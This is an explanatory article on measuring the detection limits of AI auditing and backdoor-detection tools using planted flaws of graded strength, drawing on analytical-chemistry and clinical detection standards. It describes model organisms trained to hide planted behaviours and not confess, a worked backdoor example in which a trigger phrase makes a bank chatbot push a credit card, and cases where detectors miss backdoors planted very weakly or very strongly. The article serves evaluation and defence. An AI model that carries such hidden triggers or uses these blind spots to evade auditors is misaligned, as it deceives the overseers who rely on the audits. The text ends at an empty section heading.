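# Measuring the detection limits of AI auditing and interpretability tools with planted signals of graded strength

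## Planted signals, clean models and detection limits

The detection limit of an auditing tool is the weakest flaw it reliably finds in an AI model. To measure it, researchers put a known flaw into a model at a chosen strength, run the tool, and record whether it reports a flaw. They repeat this at other strengths and on models without the flaw. Analytical chemists have long used this procedure, and a laboratory that reports finding no lead in a water sample also has to state how much lead its instrument could have missed.

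Auditing tools prompt or probe a model to bring out behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. Many of them need only the model's input and output text. Interpretability tools examine the model's internals, mainly its activations, which are the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tool configurations from both families. In prefilling, for instance, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Among the interpretability tools, a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features that a person can name, and the logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into an early guess at the next word. Other tools retrain the model slightly and check what behaviour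 appears. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this with a small fixed dataset, and the auditor need not know what triggers the hidden behaviour.

If an auditor runs such a tool on a commercial model and finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed a flaw. If the tool reports a flaw, the auditor has no list of the model's actual flaws to check it against. Researchers therefore test their tools on models that carry a planted signal, a flaw they added deliberately, so they know what the tool should find. They call a model trained to have a known undesired behaviour, for use as a test subject, a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess.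 An AI agent investigated each model and wrote down ten guesses, and a second AI model compared the guesses with the planted behaviour.

### A backdoor as a test case

Suppose a bank finetunes a chat model, meaning it trains an existing model further, on 10,000 example conversations. Before training, an experimenter picks 100 of them, adds the words "harbour lantern" to the customer's question and rewrites the reply to recommend a particular credit card. The trained model recommends that card when those two words appear and otherwise answers normally. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The poison count, the number of training examples that carry the planted signal, is 100, and the poisoning rate, their share of the training set, is 1%. The experimenter tests the model on 200 new questions that contain the trigger. If 180 of the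 replies recommend the card, the attack success rate is 90%. A clean model, used for comparison, is trained in the same way on the same conversations, but with those 100 left unchanged.

The poisoning rate is a nominal strength set by the experimenter, and it does not guarantee the delivered strength, which is the attack success rate that the trained model shows. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model, trained with between 0 and 50 poisoned examples. The detector tried a battery of possible triggers on each adapter and recorded how often the most effective one set off the planted behaviour. That rate was 0.02 for both the clean adapter and the adapter with five poisoned examples, but rose to 0.28 with 15 examples and 1.00 with 25. The adapter with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, so the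 detector was right to pass it, and scoring that pass as a miss would count a failure of the planting as a failure of the detector.

For this reason, careful experimenters measure how strongly a model shows the planted behaviour before they count how often a detector finds it. For example, in the tests of *HalluProbe* (2026), a backdoor detector for models that handle images and text, one attack used colour as its trigger and succeeded 88% to 91% of the time on the three types of model tested. If the planted behaviour has no trigger, the check needs a baseline, because ordinary models sometimes show behaviours such as flattery too. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for each behaviour, had an AI model score every response from 0 to 10, and calculated the share that scored 5 or more. They compared this share with the rate in the original Llama model, which had none of the added training.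 All the planted models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original.

Running a tool on clean models shows what it outputs when there is nothing to find. Some tools also need a clean model to work. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses the differences between a suspect model and a clean reference model, so the auditor does not have to specify in advance what behaviour to look for. A fair test of such a detector needs clean models other than the reference, because comparing the reference with itself would show no difference.

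A tool's success depends on how much its readings differ between planted and clean models. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that measures how often a large model accepts the words that a small draft model proposes, and treats low acceptance as suspicious. The attacks in its main experiments fired almost every time, and at most 0.3% of the inputs with a trigger produced a reading in the normal range. A backdoor that fires on only some of those inputs leaves more readings in that range, and the detector misses them. Detection also gets worse at low poisoning rates. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes the low scores in its main results, for both its own detector and its rivals, to its choice of a low poisoning rate. It notes that the original papers for the rival detectors used much higher rates and reported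 much higher scores. A detection score is therefore of little use for judging a tool unless it is reported with the strength of the planted signal.

### Currie's three levels

Chemists had a version of this problem in the 1960s, when laboratories stated detection limits for their instruments but defined the term differently. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how the chemist Lloyd Currie compared eight common definitions in 1968. He applied each to the same simple measurement, a 10-minute count of a radioactive source with a detector that registers 10% of the decays and picks up 20 background counts a minute. The largest detection limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Some definitions had no statistical justification or a wrong one, and chemists were using the same terms for both the amount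 an instrument can detect and the much larger amount it can measure well.

Currie's remedy was to separate three questions and give each its own number.

- The critical level, L_C, answers the question "is this reading a detection?" It is a threshold for the reading in hand.
- The detection limit, L_D, is the true amount that the procedure will usually detect.
- The determination limit, L_Q, is the amount above which the procedure can measure to a stated precision.

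L_C is used to judge a result after the measurement. The other two limits describe the measurement procedure, and a laboratory can calculate them before measuring any samples.

The derivation starts from a blank, a sample with none of the substance in it. The instrument still gives a reading, from stray radiation or electrical noise. The net signal is the reading minus the average blank reading. Over many blanks, the net signal scatters around zero. The derivation assumes that this scatter follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ, which measures how wide the curve is.

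A laboratory that wants to call a detection on no more than 5% of blanks needs the point that only 5% of the curve exceeds. On a bell curve that point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so

L_C = 1.645σ.

Now let the sample contain some of the substance, in an amount whose true net signal is exactly L_C. The readings scatter around L_C as the blanks scattered around zero. The bell curve is symmetrical, so half of them fall below the threshold, and the laboratory misses the substance half the time. A true signal at the critical level is a coin toss. To bring the misses down to 5%, the true signal has to sit far enough above L_C that only 5% of readings fall back below it. If the scatter has not changed, that takes another 1.645σ:

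L_D = L_C + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

The chance of detection rises with signal strength. It is 5% for a blank, 26% for a true signal of 1σ, 50% at 1.645σ, 80% at about 2.5σ, 95% at 3.29σ and 99% at 4σ. A detection curve plots this chance against signal strength, and L_D is the strength at which the curve reaches 95%.

The determination limit depends on how precise the measurement must be. Currie chose a relative standard deviation of 10%, which gives L_Q = 10σ, about three times the detection limit.

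All this assumes a "well-known" blank, which the laboratory has measured so often that subtracting its average adds no noise. In a paired measurement, the laboratory instead reads the sample once, reads a blank once, and takes the difference. Each reading has the blank's standard deviation, σ_B. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the difference has a variance of 2σ_B² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ_B, or 1.414σ_B. Multiplying 1.645, 3.29 and 10 by 1.414 gives the factors that textbooks have reprinted ever since.

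| | L_C | L_D | L_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known blank | 1.645σ_B | 3.29σ_B | 10σ_B |
| Paired measurement | 2.33σ_B | 4.65σ_B | 14.1σ_B |

The penalty shrinks quickly with more blanks. Averaging n blank readings gives a multiplier of √(1 + 1/n), which is only 1.05 when n is ten. Someone who compares one suspect AI model with a single clean one is in the situation shown in the lower row of the table, but is worse off than the chemist because one clean model cannot be used to estimate σ_B.

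In Currie's own measurement, a background of 20 counts a minute for ten minutes gives 200 counts. Radioactive counts follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so σ_B is √200, or 14.1 counts. With a well-known blank, L_C is 23 counts above background and L_D is 47. A sample with more activity also scatters more, and allowing for that adds 2.71 counts, which puts L_D at 49. The determination limit changes more. The formula gives 141 counts above background, but at that level the standard deviation is √341, or 13% of the signal. It falls to 10% only when the source reaches 200 counts. The factors 3.29 and 10 hold only if σ stays the same from the blank up to the limit.

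The case of zero background carries over to AI audits almost unchanged. With no background, a single count proves that something is there, so L_C is zero. The detection limit is then the average count at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%, which is 3.00 because e⁻³ is just under 0.05. An auditor who reads a model's answers one by one, and would never mistake an innocent answer for the planted behaviour, also has zero background. If the behaviour appears independently in each answer with probability p, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching it in n answers when n × p is about 3. The detection limit is therefore a behaviour that appears in about 6% of answers if the auditor reads 50, or 1% if the auditor reads about 300.

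Altshuler and Pasternack distinguished the threshold from the limit before Currie did, in *Statistical Measures of the Lower Limit of Detection of a Radioactivity Counter* (1963). They used the terms "minimum significant measured activity" and "minimum detectable true activity". The current international standard for radiation measurements, ISO 11929, uses "decision threshold" and "detection limit", according to guidance from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The main international bodies had agreed on the concepts by the end of the 1990s, according to Currie (1999), in *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*. But the EPA (2015), the US environmental agency, says in its radiochemistry manual that the subject still causes confusion and disagreement among radiochemists and project managers.

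An older definition is part of the reason. The glossary of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, defines the limit of detection as the mean of the blanks plus k times their standard deviation, with k chosen for the desired confidence. This formula accounts for false positives but not for misses. A laboratory that sets k to 3 and uses the result as both its threshold and its stated limit will raise a false alarm on roughly one blank in 700, but will miss half of all samples that sit exactly at that limit.

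### The clinical version

Hospital laboratories use a variant that fits AI tools better, because it measures the scatter of weak samples and does not assume that they scatter like blanks. It comes from CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*, a guideline from the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute that goes by the number EP17. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give its two formulas, where SD is the standard deviation:

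limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-level sample

The limit of blank is Currie's critical level on the scale of the raw reading, before background subtraction, and the limit of detection is L_D on the same scale. Both formulas assume normally distributed readings. For other distributions, the guideline has methods that don't need this assumption, such as ranking the blank readings. The limit of quantification is the lowest level at which measurement error meets a preset goal. According to CLSI, the limit of blank is always below the limit of detection, which may equal the limit of quantification but never exceeds it.

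Blanks are cheap, and the traditional shortcut for estimating a detection limit was to run about 20 of them and add two or three standard deviations to the mean. Armbruster and Pry quote the criticism that this practice "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Blanks show how the instrument reads without the substance, but not whether a small amount of it would change the reading. EP17 therefore specifies both blanks and low-level samples. It recommends 60 of each for a manufacturer establishing a limit and 20 for a laboratory verifying one, and the manufacturer should spread the work over at least two instruments and two batches of reagent. No more than 5% of the samples that contain the substance at the claimed limit should read below the limit of blank. If more do, the claimed limit is too low, and the laboratory starts again with a stronger sample.

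The samples must also be prepared independently. Pineda-Cevallos, Castañón Apilánez and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine*, applied the guideline to three substances in blood serum. They prepared five independent blanks and injected each into the instrument twelve times, working over five days. For the low-level sample, they diluted serum twentyfold, prepared it six times, and again injected each preparation twelve times. Twelve injections of one preparation share any error made in preparing it, so they don't measure how much preparations vary. In an AI test, the equivalent of a preparation is a training run with its own seed, the random number that determines the run's chance choices. Running a thousand prompts on one clean model measures that model very precisely, but not how much clean models vary. *When Is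 Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of audits that look for test questions in a model's training data, applies a similar rule. It counts all the repeated answers to one test question as a single outcome, because treating them as independent would inflate the sample size.

A worked example shows the clinical formulas on an AI tool, with invented figures. The tool gives every model a suspicion score between 0 and 1. On 60 clean models, each trained with its own seed, the scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. On 60 models with a backdoor planted at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation 0.08. Then

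limit of blank = 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.282

limit of detection = 0.282 + 1.645 × 0.08 = 0.414.

The tool raises an alarm at any score above 0.282. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the backdoored models average 0.38, which is below the detection limit of 0.414. The bell curve puts 11% of those models below the alarm threshold, more than the 5% the guideline allows. The experimenter trains another 60 models at a poisoning rate of 1% and finds a mean of 0.45 with the same spread, which leaves about 2% below the threshold. The limit therefore lies between the two rates, and if the mean score rises in a straight line from one to the other, it reaches 0.414 at a poisoning rate of about 0.74%. The formulas give the limit only as a tool score. Converting it to a poisoning rate is easy to forget, but readers need that figure to know how weak a flaw the tool can find.

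Currie's complaint applies to the same figures on a small scale, because the recipes still differ. Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry (2021), in *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories*, give the limit of detection as the blank mean plus 3.3 standard deviations of the blank. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses "limit of blank" for the plain mean of the blanks and adds three standard deviations of the low-level sample. The table applies these and other recipes to the invented data. The last column gives the share of models that the tool would catch if their average score were exactly at the supposed limit, with a threshold of 0.282 and a spread of 0.08.

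| Recipe for the limit of detection | Limit (score) | Models caught at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blank mean + 2 SD of blanks | 0.300 | 59% |
| Blank mean + 3 SD of blanks | 0.350 | 80% |
| Blank mean + 3.3 SD of blanks | 0.365 | 85% |
| EP17 | 0.414 | 95% |
| Blank mean + 3 SD of low-level sample | 0.440 | 98% |
| Blank mean + 10 SD of blanks | 0.700 | over 99.9% |

The recipe that uses 3.3 standard deviations of the blank is Currie's 3.29σ, rounded. It gives a 95% detection probability only if scores for the backdoored models vary no more than scores for the clean ones. Here they vary more, and the tool misses three times the expected 5% of backdoored models. A detection limit is hard to interpret unless it is reported with its false-positive rate and detection probability.

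### From chemical terms to AI terms

Most of the chemical vocabulary has a counterpart in tests of AI tools.

| Chemistry | AI counterpart | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Substance sought (analyte) | Planted signal | Close |
| Amount or concentration | Planted strength: nominal (poisoning rate, poison count) or delivered (attack success rate) | Loose: no common unit |
| Sample with a known amount added | Model organism | Loose: the experimenter sets the training data, and training decides the result |
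| Blank | Clean model | Fairly close: free of the planted signal, perhaps not of other flaws |
| Independent preparation | Training run with a new seed | Close |
| Instrument reading | Tool score | Close where the tool gives a number |
| Critical level, limit of blank, decision threshold | Alarm threshold | Close |
| Error of the first kind, α | False-positive rate | Exact |
| Error of the second kind, β | Miss rate, or 1 minus the detection probability | Exact |
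| Detection limit, limit of detection | Detection limit | Close, once the unit of strength is stated |
| Determination limit, limit of quantification | Strength above which the score shows how strong the flaw is | Loose: a tool that only raises alarms has none |

The statistical rows transfer easily because they concern decisions under noise and don't depend on chemistry. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* already frames its audits this way, capping the false-positive rate and relating the probability of detection to the share of test questions the model saw in training.

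The row for amount is the weakest. A milligram of lead is the same amount in any sample, and two milligrams are twice as much, but misalignment has no such unit. Some AI flaws do have a natural unit. Leaked test questions can be measured by the share that leaked, and *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns audits that look for kinds of question on which a model makes unusually many errors, uses percentage points of excess error. Its simulations plant an excess of 5, 10 or 15 points over an error rate of 40%. It makes its blanks by shuffling the errors at random among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit reports in them is false. For a secret loyalty or a tendency to flatter, the experimenter has to choose a measure, such as the poisoning rate or the share of responses that an AI judge scores at 5 or more out of 10, and a different judge or cut-off would change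 every number. A tool with a detection limit of 1% poisoning for one behaviour and 2% for another is not in any clear sense twice as sensitive to the first.

A chemist who adds a weighed amount of a substance to a sample knows that it is there, but someone who adds poisoned examples to a dataset knows only what went into the training, as the adapter with five poisoned examples showed. An AI detection curve can therefore be plotted against nominal or delivered strength, and the two can give different detection limits. The blank is also less certain. A clean model lacks the planted signal, but it comes from the same base model and much the same data, and may have flaws that nobody planted. If a tool flags one of those flaws, the experimenter records a false positive although the tool was right. Currie listed the nature of the blank among the difficulties that remained in chemistry after the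 standards bodies had agreed on terms, along with scatter that changes with concentration and nonlinear responses.

That last difficulty is more serious in AI. The step from L_C to L_D relies on the reading rising with the amount of the substance, so that a procedure that detects the substance at the limit also detects it above the limit. An AI auditing tool's score need not rise with the strength of the flaw, and for some tools it falls. The formulas can then give a detection limit above which the tool still misses flaws. To check for this, the experimenter has to plant stronger signals as well as weaker ones.

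## What a test at one planted strength hides

The simplest test of an auditing tool uses one flaw planted at one strength, and the tool passes if it raises an alarm. The result depends on both the tool's sensitivity and the strength the experimenter chose for the flaw, so a single pass or fail cannot separate the two.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Two backdoor detectors, tool A and tool B, have detection curves of the same logistic shape, an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. If x is the poisoning rate and m is the rate at which the tool finds half of the backdoored models, the chance of detection is

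P = 1 / (1 + (m/x)³).

The exponent, 3, sets how steeply the curve rises with the logarithm of the poisoning rate. The value of m is 0.5% for tool A and 4% for tool B. For simplicity, we assume that neither tool raises false alarms.

| Poisoning rate | Backdoored models tool A finds | Backdoored models tool B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 89% | 2% |
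| 4% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 94% |

Tool A reaches 95% detection at a poisoning rate of 1.3%, and tool B at 10.7%. An experimenter who plants one backdoor at 10% will see both tools find it about 94% of the time, and will probably conclude that they are equally good. The experimenter would need to test 49 models backdoored at that rate to have a 95% chance of seeing tool B miss even one. At 1%, a single model has an 88% chance of showing the difference, with tool A finding the backdoor and tool B missing it. At 0.1%, both tools nearly always miss the backdoor, so the test hides the difference again.

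The test at 10% overstates how well tool B finds backdoors planted at 1%. Both tools find more than 99% of backdoors planted at 20%, so the test at 0.1% understates how well they work at that strength.

### Strong plants

A test has reached its ceiling when nearly every tool gets a perfect score. Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran two related detectors at lower and higher poisoning rates in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Their results show how much a strong planted signal can inflate a tool's score.

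Both detectors examine image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. For each class, the older detector, MMBD, searches for an input that makes the classifier score that class above the runner-up by the widest possible margin. A backdoor tends to make the classifier overconfident about the class it points to, so MMBD raises an alarm if one class has an unusually wide margin. Some ordinary classes also have wide margins because their pictures are easy to tell apart from the rest, and these can mask the backdoor. The newer version, MMBD-CSO, uses ten clean pictures of each class to estimate the class's normal features and penalises the search for relying on them, so most of the remaining margin comes from the backdoor's trigger.

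For each attack, the researchers used the lowest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate of about 90%. They repeated four of the attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right class.

| Attack | Lower poisoning rate | MMBD, lower rate | MMBD-CSO, lower rate | MMBD, 10% | MMBD-CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warps the picture slightly) | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
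| IAD (trigger differs from picture to picture) | 5% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| LC (poisoned pictures keep their correct labels) | 5% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| Bpp (coarsens the colours) | 1% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

Averaged over the four attacks, MMBD found 49% of the backdoors at the lower rates and 83% at the 10% rate, while MMBD-CSO found 71% and 95%. The gap between the two detectors narrowed from 46 points to 22 on LC and from 36 to 22 on Bpp, and stayed the same on the other two attacks. Each lower-rate score comes from five detector runs on each of ten models, so a single model can change a score by ten points. The two-point difference on WaNet is one run in fifty, which is too small to be meaningful.

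The Bpp row is the most worrying because the low poisoning rate made the backdoor hard to detect without making it weak. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoor worked on 99.6% of the pictures with the trigger, but MMBD found it in none of the models.

Detectors can also reach the maximum score at a low poisoning rate if the trigger is easy to find. One of the other attacks laid a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, eight of the ten detector versions in the comparison scored 100% on it. On Bpp at 1%, the same eight scored between 0% and 36%. The chessboard results alone would have given no reason to prefer any of the eight.

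The poisoning rate also helps explain why the rival detectors scored higher in their original papers. UNICORN's paper reported that it found 95% of backdoors triggered by a small patch, at a poisoning rate of 5%. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis planted the same kind of backdoor at 0.1%, UNICORN found 54%. For the detector BTI-DBF, the corresponding figures were 100% and 72%, although it also flagged every clean model in the retest. The retest differed from the original tests in more than the poisoning rate, so the rate may not explain the whole drop.

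Testing at several strengths does not locate the detection limit if all of them are too high. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) describes a detector for poisoned examples in a dataset. With one threshold, it found every poisoned example at a poisoning rate of 5% and at every higher rate tested. The detection limit must be at or below 5%, but the test cannot show where. With a stricter threshold, the detector found about 79% of the poisoned examples at both 20% and 30%. Detection there seems to level off below 95%, the usual criterion for the detection limit, so the detector may never meet that criterion even if more poison is planted.

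A result from a strong plant sometimes holds at a weaker strength. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) concerns models that classify graphs, which are networks of linked points such as molecules. The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, and the researchers worried that this had inflated their detector's scores. They repeated the test at 10%, and detection remained strong. The repeat took little work and addressed their concern, but two strengths are not enough to locate a detection limit.

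### Weak plants

At the other end of the curve, a test hits its floor when nearly every tool fails. In the Bpp test at 1%, MMBD and an older detector called Neural Cleanse both scored 0%. MMBD found two thirds of these backdoors at 10%, so the 1% result alone would wrongly suggest that it cannot detect this type at all.

Whether such a failure matters depends on the flaws the auditor needs to catch. Suppose a company buys a fifth of its training data from one contractor and fears that the contractor has poisoned that entire fifth. Tool B from the invented example would find that backdoor 99% of the time. In a test with 1% of the data poisoned, tool B would score 2%, and the company would reject a tool that suits its purpose.

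*PiDAn* (2022) gives a real case where the right verdict is debatable. Its detector raises an alarm when an anomaly index exceeds 3. At poisoning rates above 10%, the index stayed above 3 in every setting. At 5% it was about 2, and the detector missed the backdoor. The paper plays down this miss because the backdoor was less effective at 5%. It succeeded 65% of the time on one set of pictures and 80% on another, whereas attackers usually want more than 95%. But an attacker with a 65% success rate who can submit two pictures has an 88% chance that at least one works, if the outcomes are independent. For many uses, missing such a backdoor is a serious flaw, and the tool should fail a test at 5%.

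A tool may also miss a very weak planted flaw because the training never produced a working flaw, as with the adapter trained on five poisoned examples.

### Curves that cross

Tools A and B have curves of the same steepness, so tool A is better at every strength. Real tools can also differ in steepness. Suppose a third tool, C, finds half of the backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 2%, and its curve has an exponent of 1 instead of 3. Its chance of detection is 1 / (1 + 2/x), where x is the poisoning rate in percent. Tool C finds more backdoors than tool B at a rate of 1% (33% compared with 2%) but fewer at 10% (83% compared with 94%). The curves cross at about 5.7%, where each tool finds 74%.

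A test at 10% would therefore rank tool B first, and a test at 1% would rank tool C first. A buyer who cares about weak backdoors needs to see the whole curve, because even a comparison of detection limits would mislead them. Tool B reaches 95% detection at a rate of 10.7% and tool C only at 38%, but tool C finds more backdoors at every rate below 5.7%.

Some published detection curves do not cross. *Pick your Poison* (2023) plotted the performance of two image-backdoor detectors against the number of poisoned training images. The paper's own detector beat Neural Cleanse at every number plotted, so a test at any one of them would have ranked the two correctly. The plots also showed that more effective attacks were easier to detect. Most experimenters expect this, and those who test with one strong plant take it for granted.

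### When stronger plants are harder to find

Detection can also get worse as the planted signal gets stronger. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They looked for poisoned pictures in the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. In a set of 2.3 million picture-caption pairs, they pasted a small black-and-white patch into some pictures and gave those pictures captions that mentioned a banana.

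The trained model maps each picture to a point in a high-dimensional space, placing similar pictures close together. The detectors take a random batch of 2,048 pictures and give each one an outlier score based on the distances to its k nearest neighbours.

- k-dist is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour.
- SLOF divides a picture's k-dist by that of each neighbour and averages the results. A score well above 1 means that the picture is more isolated than its neighbours.
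- LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the picture.

The researchers summarised each detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Poisoning rate | k | LID | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
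| 0.01% | 16 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 16 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 256 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch rarely contains more than one poisoned picture. The patch is so distinctive that the model places this picture far from all the others, so its 16 nearest neighbours are clean and distant. At 10%, the batch contains about 205 poisoned pictures, which the model groups together because they share the patch. The 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture are now other poisoned pictures, which are close to it and about as isolated as it is, so its SLOF score falls towards 1. Raising k from 16 to 256 neighbours makes the neighbourhood larger than the poisoned group, so it includes clean pictures and the contrast with them returns.

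The larger neighbourhood did not rescue LID, whose ranking had turned upside down. The usual estimate of LID is

LID = 1 / (average of ln(r_k/r_i)),

where r_i is the distance to the ith neighbour and r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. If all the neighbours lie between 95% and 100% of the farthest distance, the estimate is about 39. If they are spread evenly between 50% and 100% of it, the estimate is about 3. A lone poisoned picture resembles the first case, because it is surrounded by emptiness and then meets many clean pictures at nearly the same distance. A poisoned picture inside a group probably resembles the second, with some neighbours near and others farther away. Huang and colleagues infer from the AUC of 0.0 that poisoned pictures have low LID scores at high poisoning rates.

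An AUC of 0.0 means that every poisoned picture scored below every clean one. An auditor who knew this could catch them all by flagging the lowest scores, but the auditor does not know the poisoning rate and so can't tell which end of the ranking to flag. Flagging both ends would not fully solve the problem, because at some poisoning rates the ranking is no better than chance. The AUC falls from 0.698 at a rate of 0.1% to 0.003 at 1%, so it must pass through 0.5 somewhere in between.

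Testing at only one planted strength would be misleading here. A test at only 0.01% would make LID look almost as good as SLOF. A test at only 10%, with the default k of 16, would make SLOF look like a poor detector, although it is nearly perfect from 0.01% to 5%. The order of SLOF and k-dist also reverses, with SLOF very slightly ahead at 0.01% and far behind at 10%.

Huang and colleagues consider poisoning rates above 5% unrealistic for data collected from the web, and keep 16 as the default. They cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% about $10,000. Their argument is a good defence of SLOF, but not of LID, which had already lost much of its accuracy at 0.1%. It is also a reason not to test web-data detectors at 10% simply because a strong backdoor is easy to plant.

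Four of the same researchers had seen a milder version of the effect earlier. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared six detectors of poisoned images at five poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. Three of the detectors were quite sensitive to the rate. The paper's own method was less sensitive, but did slightly worse above 5% against four of the twelve attacks.

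Extra poisoned examples can also make a backdoor more selective, and so harder to find. Yang, Miller and Kesidis planted a backdoor meant to make the classifier mistake one particular class for another. With ordinary poisoning, the trigger also made the classifier misclassify 54% of pictures from the remaining classes in the same way. The researchers then added pictures from those classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. Increasing these extra pictures from zero to 0.3% of the training set raised the total poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The unwanted errors fell to 12% and MMBD-CSO's detection rate fell from 96% to 46%, while the attack success rate stayed between 87% and 94%.

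For some detectors, the problem is how the model represents the backdoor internally. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studied backdoors in models that reason in internal vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written words. One of the detectors, a spectral probe, takes an unlabeled mix of ordinary and triggered inputs and finds the direction in which their internal vectors vary most. If the backdoor causes most of that variation, the probe can separate the triggered inputs from the rest.

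On a set of true-or-false logic questions, the probe's AUC was 0.500 for the clean model, 0.852 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.992 at 5%, but it fell to 0.587 at 10%. Parekh describes the internal vectors as partly converged in the 5% model and fully converged in the 10% model, where the vectors for triggered inputs matched the pattern for the wrong answer. In the 10% model, the main direction of variation separated "true" from "false" and no longer separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

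The attack success rate barely reflected this change. It was 99.5% in the 5% model and 100% in the 10% model, so an experimenter who looked only at the models' answers would have called the two backdoors equally strong. The drop in AUC was also specific to this probe and these questions. On a second dataset, with several possible answers to each question, the probe still had an AUC of 0.931 on the fully converged model. A different probe, trained on labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, scored 1.0 at every poisoning rate, so the vectors still contained evidence of the backdoor. The results cover only one model at each rate, so some of the drop could be chance variation between training runs.

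Detectors for more conventional language models have a related weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors trained less intensely than the default were harder to detect than default ones in 12 of 18 comparisons, and backdoors trained more intensely were also harder to detect in 12 of 18. Detectors differed in which of the two kinds they handled worse.

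### The hook effect

Medical laboratories have long dealt with tests that fail on the most concentrated samples. Many hormone tests use two antibodies. One, fixed to a surface, captures the hormone, and the other carries a label that produces the signal. A hormone molecule bound to both antibodies forms a "sandwich". After the laboratory washes away everything loose, the number of sandwiches shows how much hormone the sample contained.

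If there is far too much hormone, different molecules fill up the two sets of antibodies. Few molecules bind to both, so the wash removes most of the labelled antibodies and the result is low. According to *Interpretation of common endocrine laboratory tests*, the "hook effect" is named for the shape of the curve, which rises with concentration and then bends down like a hook. The effect can also occur at lower concentrations if the manufacturer puts too little antibody in the kit.

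The error can hide the most serious cases. Some large pituitary tumours release huge amounts of the hormone prolactin. According to *Controversial issues in the management of hyperprolactinemia and prolactinomas*, a test with a hook usually reports such levels as normal or only slightly raised.

Where the curve turns can depend on the sample as well as the test. *Multiplex lateral flow assay development for snake venom detection in biological matrices* tested a strip for snake venom at concentrations of up to 1,000,000 nanograms per millilitre. For one group of snakes, the signal began to fall above 10,000 in urine and some types of blood plasma, but only above 100,000 in serum. A laboratory that checked for the hook only in serum would set the upper limit of the safe range ten times too high for urine.

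The remedy is to dilute the sample and test it again. *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* explains that dilution normally lowers the reading but raises it if there is a hook. Manufacturers are also expected to check for the problem in advance. *Key points of technical review for the registration of SARS-CoV-2 antigen/antibody tests* calls for them to test a series of dilutions from several highly concentrated samples, with three to five repeats of each, and to state the result in the instructions for use.

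SLOF's failure at 10% closely resembles a hook. With k set to 16, SLOF compares each picture with its 16 nearest neighbours, and a poisoned picture's neighbours are all poisoned too. Raising k to 256 is like adding more antibody. An auditor could in principle also dilute a suspect dataset by mixing its pictures with known clean ones and scoring them again. Nobody can dilute a finished model, so the developers of a detector that works on finished models have to look for a hook beforehand by testing it on models with very strong plants.

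### When one strength is enough

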